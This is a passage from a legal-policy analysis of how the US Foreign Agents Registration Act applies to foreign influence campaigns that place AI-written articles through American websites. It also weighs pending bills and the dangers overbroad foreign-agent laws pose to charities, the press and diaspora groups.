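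The unwitting site owners and commentators escape punishment because a FARA conviction requires a wilful violation. This protection, which Barry welcomes, is fair to Americans who spread foreign propaganda without realising it, but it leaves their readers no better informed. The Justice Department can still tell such people to register, and it doesn't have to accept their account of their motives. In its March 2024 opinion on social media work, it told an American organisation to register even though the organisation had denied any intention of influencing the public (Department of Justice, 2024).

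Longer chains of subcontractors create a different problem. Suppose the knowing firm hires an American freelancer to approach the sites. The site owners are then acting at the freelancer's request, so the government must rely on FARA's clause about go-betweens. Even if the campaign provides only 1 per cent of the freelancer's income, the clause applies on a literal reading, because foreign money paid for all of the freelancer's work on the campaign. A court might instead ask whether foreign money supports the freelancer's business as a whole, in which case the owners would not be agents.

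The number of articles is less of a problem for prosecutors than it first appears, because the government has to investigate 83 people and companies rather than 5,000 articles. FARA has no minimum amount of activity, so an owner who ran one article raises much the same legal question as an owner who ran 83.

Covington puts the register at about 550 registrants, so this campaign alone would add 15 per cent if everyone in it had to register. Barry cites a 1990 audit which found that only about half of the foreign lobbyists who should have registered had done so, and a 2016 report that the FARA Unit often began investigating only after reading about a possible violation in the press. A small site running advertising copy is much less likely than a lobbyist to attract a reporter's attention.

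The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) fairly criticises American enforcement as reactive and case by case, leaving the infrastructure behind these operations largely alone. But in a campaign like this one, a single successful investigation could expose most of the network.

### Placement is still the traceable step

AI may change less than these gaps suggest, because it mainly replaces writers, who were often abroad already. The Internet Research Agency's staff worked in St Petersburg, where American prosecutors could not arrest them. Replacing such staff with a model removes people who might have leaked documents or testified, but it hardly changes who could be brought to trial.

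The American cases support this view. Eileen Wang received articles that were already written, and RT spent most of its Tenet Media money on commentators with established audiences. In both cases, the best evidence showed how the sponsor reached the audience.

Placing articles in the example still depends on local people, because the three firms have to find outlets, send them the articles and pay them. An investigator who starts with one site can follow its invoice to a marketing firm, and that firm's accounts will list the other sites it paid. The unwitting owners are hard to prosecute, but they make good witnesses because they have little to hide and can hand over their emails. Covington reports that the Justice Department looks for evidence of "tasking" by the foreign principal, and the contractor's messages to the knowing firm would probably contain it.

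If that firm had registered, it would have had to file its contract and a detailed statement of how it spent the money. Readers could then have learned, without any investigation, which sites it paid. Barry argues that the structure of modern disinformation campaigns makes it nearly impossible to identify an agent under FARA. That argument fits anonymous bots whose posts strangers happen to share, but it is too pessimistic about a campaign that hires marketing firms.

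The strongest reply is that automated writing also changes how articles are placed. When every article took hours to write, a campaign could supply original copy to only a limited number of outlets. A contractor with a model can offer free articles to many more. A free article creates no invoice, and a site owner who runs a few of them has an innocent explanation. Local people are still involved, but each may have done less and may have fewer records.

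### If software also places the articles

In a second version, the contractor's system takes over the marketing firms' work. It writes to site owners and commentators in the name of an invented advertising agency, agrees terms and delivers the articles. In a third version, it also replaces the sites and commentators with invented ones. The table leaves out companies that sell ordinary internet services.

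| Version | Americans involved | Who know about the government | Best legal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms place the articles | 83 | One firm | FARA, Section 951 or conspiracy charges against that firm or its staff |
| Software places the articles | 80 | None | Civil FARA orders; conspiracy charges against people abroad |
| Software also replaces sites and commentators | None | None | Conspiracy charges against people abroad; sanctions and money laundering law, if they apply |

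Once the firms are removed, the owners deal directly with a foreign contractor, so the government no longer needs FARA's clause about go-betweens. The owners' duty to register may therefore be clearer in law, but they are less likely to discover it because the invented agency can claim to be American.

Losing the firm that knows it is working for a foreign government is much more serious, because prosecutors no longer have a defendant in the United States who agreed to take that government's direction. They could charge the official and the contractor with conspiring to deceive the Justice Department about who should register, which was the theory in the Internet Research Agency case. But a trial would again depend on the official and the contractor coming to court.

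Prosecutors might struggle to prove a conspiracy even if the owner guessed the truth and carried on. If a contractor's employee had sent the messages, the owner's replies would be evidence of an agreement between two people. If software sent them and nobody at the contractor had heard of the owner, the defence could argue that the owner had no one to agree with. Contract law in most American states recognises deals that software makes without human review, but a conspiracy requires people to take part knowingly. Section 951 raises the same difficulty because, in the Fourth Circuit's view, a foreign government and its agent must both agree.

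Prosecutors could reasonably argue that the contractor, by setting up the system to recruit publishers, agreed in advance to work with anyone who accepted, and that members of a conspiracy do not have to know one another. A court might well accept this argument if the owner had run dozens of articles and sent back reports, but it would be less likely to accept it if the owner had only answered one email.

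In the third version, the contractor no longer acts "through any other person" in the United States, because software is not a person. Whether FARA applies would then depend entirely on the department's untested view that a website is within the country if Americans can see it.

Some companies are already working towards this. In September 2025, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology firm, described a network of AI personas that profile targets and adapt messages in real time. The Regulatory Review reports that one internal dossier showed the system had targeted 117 members of Congress. The documents are better evidence of what the company intended than of whether it changed anyone's mind.

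In the second version, payments would still help investigators. An owner's bank records would show which account paid for the articles, and that might support sanctions or a seizure even if the account holder never faced trial. In the third version, no American outlet receives any money, but the sponsor also gives up the trust that real outlets have earned. DC Weekly's invented story about Zelensky's yachts reached a large audience only after real people repeated it. To use a trusted local name, a sponsor still has to approach someone who has one, and that person can keep the messages as evidence.

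## Proposed changes to the law, and their cost to lawful speech

Expanding FARA to cover more of the site owners and commentators in that example would also bring in more people who are not acting covertly. Barry thinks FARA already covers too many such people while missing most covert online campaigns. He wants Congress to narrow it and write a separate statute for foreign digital misinformation. Most of the bills now before Congress would widen FARA instead.

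### A narrower FARA and a new statute

Under Barry's proposal, someone would be an agent only if they consented to a foreign principal's control, so acting at a principal's request would no longer be enough. Only governments, political parties and those acting for them would count as foreign principals. "Political activities" would mean work intended to change government policy or decisions, and would no longer include attempts to influence the public. A minimum threshold would exempt trivial activity.

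ICNL, which tracks laws on non-profits, also supports a definition based on control. The narrower definition of a foreign principal comes from Nick Robinson, an ICNL lawyer whose research Barry uses throughout. Robinson argues that the present wording is so broad that someone who passed on a weather report from Bali for a foreign principal would seem to be an "information-service employee", and someone who answered a French friend's question about American trade policy might have to register too.

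But Barry's changes would also exclude a lot of covert publishing. Eileen Wang's articles and Tenet Media's videos were meant for the public, not for officials. FARA's "publicity agent" category might still cover them, but Barry doesn't explain what would happen to that category. Investigators who had traced an order only as far as a foreign consultancy would also have to prove that the consultancy was acting for a government.

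One could reply that courts already borrow from ordinary agency law. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* notes that they have consulted the Restatements, the standard summaries of that law. But the Irish Northern Aid court expressly refused to require control, so Barry's definition would be a big change. His narrower definition of a foreign principal is easier to defend. It would exempt charities and companies with ordinary private ties abroad, and most of the covert campaigns that prosecutors have charged allegedly served governments.

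The separate misinformation statute, which Barry has not drafted, is meant to deal with anonymous operators abroad, whom FARA hardly reaches. He considers a simpler fix, extending FARA to political activities "aimed at the United States", but warns that this could cover foreign journalists and academics who post online.

A statute against misinformation would face a constitutional problem that FARA largely avoids. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. The Eleventh Circuit upheld Section 951 partly because it applies regardless of the agent's message. A misinformation statute would also miss much covert content, which is often true or a matter of opinion. A law against using an invented person to hide a foreign government's role, similar to Britain's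 rule on misrepresentation, would be easier to defend, but it still wouldn't bring a contractor in Moscow to court.

### Late registration and document demands

The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Agents Transparency Act* (2025) would reverse the *Wynn* ruling by letting courts order someone to register while the person is an agent "or at any time thereafter". The change would also apply to work done in the five years before the bill became law. Senators Chuck Grassley and Gary Peters sponsor the bill with one other senator from each party. Grassley's *Grassley, Peters Introduce Foreign Agents Transparency Act* argues that unregistered agents still owe disclosure to the public after they leave the job.

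This would help with short campaigns, though readers might learn who paid only after an election. But former agents could face these orders for the rest of their lives. And if Congress makes the duty to register continue after an agent's work ends, the five-year limit on criminal charges that the court applied in *McGoff* might never start to run. A clause preserving the existing limit would fix this.

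The bill also has a drafting problem. Its effective-date clauses refer to "any individual" who serves as an agent, so a marketing firm could argue that the new rules don't apply to companies.

A different bill would help the FARA Unit find out who is paying. The unit can send letters of inquiry, but it cannot compel anyone to answer them. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency Act* would create civil penalties for failing to register and let the Attorney General issue civil investigative demands, which can require documents, written answers or testimony before the government has sued anyone. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Supports FARA Bill Repeal LDA Exemption*, the Justice Department supported this power in an earlier Congress and told legislators that lacking it hampered the unit.

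In the farming example, officials could demand one site owner's invoices without a search warrant and could use them to trace the marketing firm. But officials could send the same demand to a newspaper or charity whose views they disliked, and answering it would cost money even if the recipient was not a foreign agent. Congress could reduce this risk by letting recipients challenge a demand in court before complying, and by protecting journalists' sources.

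### Bills aimed at hostile countries and at charities

The U.S. Senate's *PAID OFF Act of 2025* (2025) has got further than either of those bills. It would deny FARA's two commercial exemptions and its exemption for registered lobbyists to agents of government bodies or companies that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba owns or controls. The change would expire after five years. Supporters quoted in Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Colleagues' Bill to Prevent Foreign Adversaries from Influencing U.S. Policy* (2026) cite lobbying for Russia's Nord Stream 2 pipeline and the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision.

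With this change, prosecutors who could prove that a state owned the client would not also have to prove that the state directed the work. It would do little about a private contractor in a third country. It would also require registration for some plainly commercial publicity, such as adverts for a Chinese state-owned airline. The short list of countries and the expiry date limit that burden.

The Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency (FRONT) Act would burden lawful speech far more. It would make non-profits register if they receive money or anything else of value from a person or organisation from six listed countries, or from any country the Secretary of State adds to the list. According to Covington's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025), even a tiny donation appears to be enough, whatever the non-profit does with it. On that reading,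 a Uyghur rights group would have to register as a foreign agent after accepting $20 from a Chinese citizen who had fled the government in Beijing.

Supporters of extending FARA to non-profits argue that China uses non-profits to influence American policy. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, a note by Wiley Rein, reports similar testimony to Congress. Even if they are right, a donation does not show that the donor asked for anything. The Foreign Funding Transparency Act would be a more proportionate way to trace the money. It would require tax-exempt groups to report foreign donations to the tax authorities, according to *House committee passes Foreign Funding Transparency Act to expose foreign donations* (Mizell, 2026).

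Two other bills deal with lobbying and would hardly affect placed articles. The Senate also passed them in each of the previous two Congresses, but the House did not (Kelner, 2026, *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports*).

| Bill | Main change | Latest recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Agents Transparency Act | Orders to register after the work has ended | Sent to Senate committee, March 2025 |
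| Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency Act | Document demands and civil penalties | Sent to committee, April 2025 |
| PAID OFF Act | Fewer exemptions for state-owned clients | Placed on Senate calendar, 27 July 2026 |
| FRONT Act | Registration of non-profits with certain foreign money | Introduced in Senate, July 2025 |
| Foreign Funding Transparency Act | Reports of foreign donations to the tax authorities | Approval by House committee, July 2026 |
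| Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act | Lobbyists name foreign governments that help direct their work | Senate passage, December 2025; waiting in the House |
| Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act | Lobbyists declare whether they are relying on FARA's lobbying exemption | Senate passage, December 2025 |
| H.R. 8809 | New definition of "foreign principal" | Sent to House Judiciary Committee, May 2026 |

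Bill dates not sourced above come from WTFVote's *Foreign Agents Transparency Act*, BillTrack50, FastDemocracy's *PAID OFF Act of 2025* and PolicySoup's *H.R. 8809*. Bills that have not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Duties on publishers, marketing firms and AI companies

None of these bills would make a publisher ask who is really paying for an article, though broadcasters already have a similar duty. Since 2021 the Federal Communications Commission has required radio and television stations that lease out airtime to ask whether a foreign government is behind the programme, and to announce it on air if so. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that stations also check the answers against government lists, because the commission had no authority to impose it.

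Extending the duty to websites and marketing firms would help where the law is weakest, which is with intermediaries who don't know about the sponsor. A dishonest client would lie, as Tenet's supposed investor did, but the lie would be in writing, and a firm that never asked would find it harder to claim it had been deceived.

The objection is that the burden falls on publishers who have done nothing wrong. After Russia bought American political adverts in 2016, Maryland required online platforms, including newspaper websites, to publish details of who had paid for political adverts. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked the state from enforcing this against the newspapers that had sued. Large companies may also stop carrying political adverts, as Google and Meta did in the European Union in 2025 because of new EU transparency rules. A duty to ask the client one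 question and keep the answer, limited to paid political content, would cost less and be easier to defend in court, but it would not cover articles that publishers run without being paid.

The law could require AI companies to verify their customers' identities or keep their customers' prompts. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud computing companies verify the identities of foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Requiring all AI companies to keep every prompt would preserve evidence of covert campaigns, but also an enormous number of unrelated private conversations. Requiring them to keep records only from accounts they have banned for suspected foreign influence would be much less intrusive. Neither record-keeping requirement would affect operators who run a downloaded model themselves.

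Labels on AI-written text would not help much either. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure for some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An article checked by a local editor would therefore need no label, and even a labeled article would not have its sponsor named on the label.

### Widening without Congress

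Several states have passed their own foreign agent laws without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown lists "Baby FARA" laws in Texas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Arkansas and Oklahoma. They typically target work for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, but their requirements and prohibitions differ. State officials could use them when the Justice Department chooses not to act. But someone who publishes one article online may have to comply with several different laws. These laws may also be vulnerable in court, because the Supreme Court has limited state measures that interfere with foreign policy. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma.

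The Justice Department has also been reading FARA more broadly. In autumn 2025, it posted 17 advisory opinions on its website without announcement, then took them down. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes four that considered whether the work mainly served foreign or domestic interests, a test from the department's proposed FARA rules, which are not yet final.

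In an October 2024 opinion, the department told an American non-profit to register because it would pay for American policymakers and journalists to attend a conference abroad. The non-profit was organising the event with a foreign research institute but spending its own money. A December 2024 opinion, which is more relevant to placed articles, treated an American film company as a "publicity agent" without considering whether its films were political, though a commercial exemption spared it from registering. If the department applied the same reasoning to a site owner who ran a foreign client's articles, the owner would need an exemption even if the articles were not political.

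Covert operators seldom ask the department for advice, so this approach mainly adds to the burden on people who are trying to comply. Withdrawing the opinions made this worse, because lawyers don't know whether the department still accepts the reasoning in them.

### Charities, the press and diaspora groups

Barry gives several examples of the department telling people to register for harmless work. A religious organisation had to register because it planned to make banners for foreign visitors to carry at a rally in Washington. A consultant had to register because the work involved teaching Americans about development and good governance for a foreign charity. Registrants must pay fees, file regular reports and be publicly listed as foreign agents, which can put off donors. Groups may give up lawful work rather than accept that label. Robinson compares the Act to a "sword of Damocles", because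 charities can't tell whether anyone will enforce it against them.

The law's breadth also lets officials choose whom to pursue. In 1951 the government prosecuted the Black scholar W.E.B. Du Bois over a petition against nuclear weapons that he had distributed for a French organisation. The court acquitted him, but Barry writes that the case ruined his career. According to Robinson, congressional investigators in 2023 and 2024 often cited FARA when targeting environmental, human rights and Palestinian rights groups. The Trump administration's NSPM-7 memorandum and its September 2026 notice have increased fears of selective enforcement, although no known FARA prosecution has followed from the memorandum.

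News organisations face a similar risk. Petti describes how members of Congress demanded a FARA investigation of Al Jazeera after one of its reporters secretly filmed pro-Israel activists. They complained about the undercover reporting and called the broadcaster's content anti-American and antisemitic. Qatar's funding of Al Jazeera is a legitimate reason to ask whether it should register, but the broadcaster's criticism of Israel's supporters is not. Diaspora groups are also at risk because their sincere support for a cause can look like obedience to a foreign government. Petti notes that Americans of Irish, Armenian and Jewish descent have long campaigned for causes that foreign governments or movements also promote.

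Barry thinks the courts are the most realistic route to reform, because Congress seems more interested in expanding FARA. No court has ruled on whether FARA as a whole is too broad for the First Amendment. But since he wrote, the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on Section 951 has made a challenge to FARA look harder.

### When disclosure becomes a punishment

FARA's defenders reply that it requires disclosure and bans nothing. That difference is important because in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the recipient asked for it. Singapore's power to block accounts would face serious constitutional problems in the United States.

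This reply is strong when the label is accurate and has no other consequences, but much weaker when officials apply the label to someone who isn't an agent. The label itself can also do harm. In *Meese v. Keene*, a California state senator who wanted to show Canadian films presented polling evidence that the term "political propaganda" could lose him votes. The Supreme Court accepted that he had grounds to sue but upheld the label. Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995.

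Russia's law shows how far a disclosure duty can be turned against critics. From 2012 it required non-profits to register as "foreign agents" if they received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), brought by 73 organisations, the European Court of Human Rights found that the law violated freedom of association. One of the court's objections, which would also apply to the FRONT Act, was that Russia treated foreign funding as foreign control without having to show that a donor directed the work.

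Russia later extended the label to media outlets and individuals, and added further penalties. Those labelled had to put a notice on everything they published, including personal social media posts, and could not teach children or stand for election. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the court concluded that the law aimed to punish and intimidate people, not to inform the public. FARA does not impose restrictions like these on private citizens, and it requires the US government to show a connection between the agent and a foreign principal that goes beyond money. Russian officials have nonetheless defended their law by comparing it to FARA.

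Georgia went further in 2025 and passed a law, with prison sentences of up to five years, that its government presented as a copy of FARA. Independent media and civil society groups expected the authorities to use it against them. FARA depends heavily on prosecutors choosing not to apply words such as "request" literally, and Georgia's government can copy those words without following that practice.
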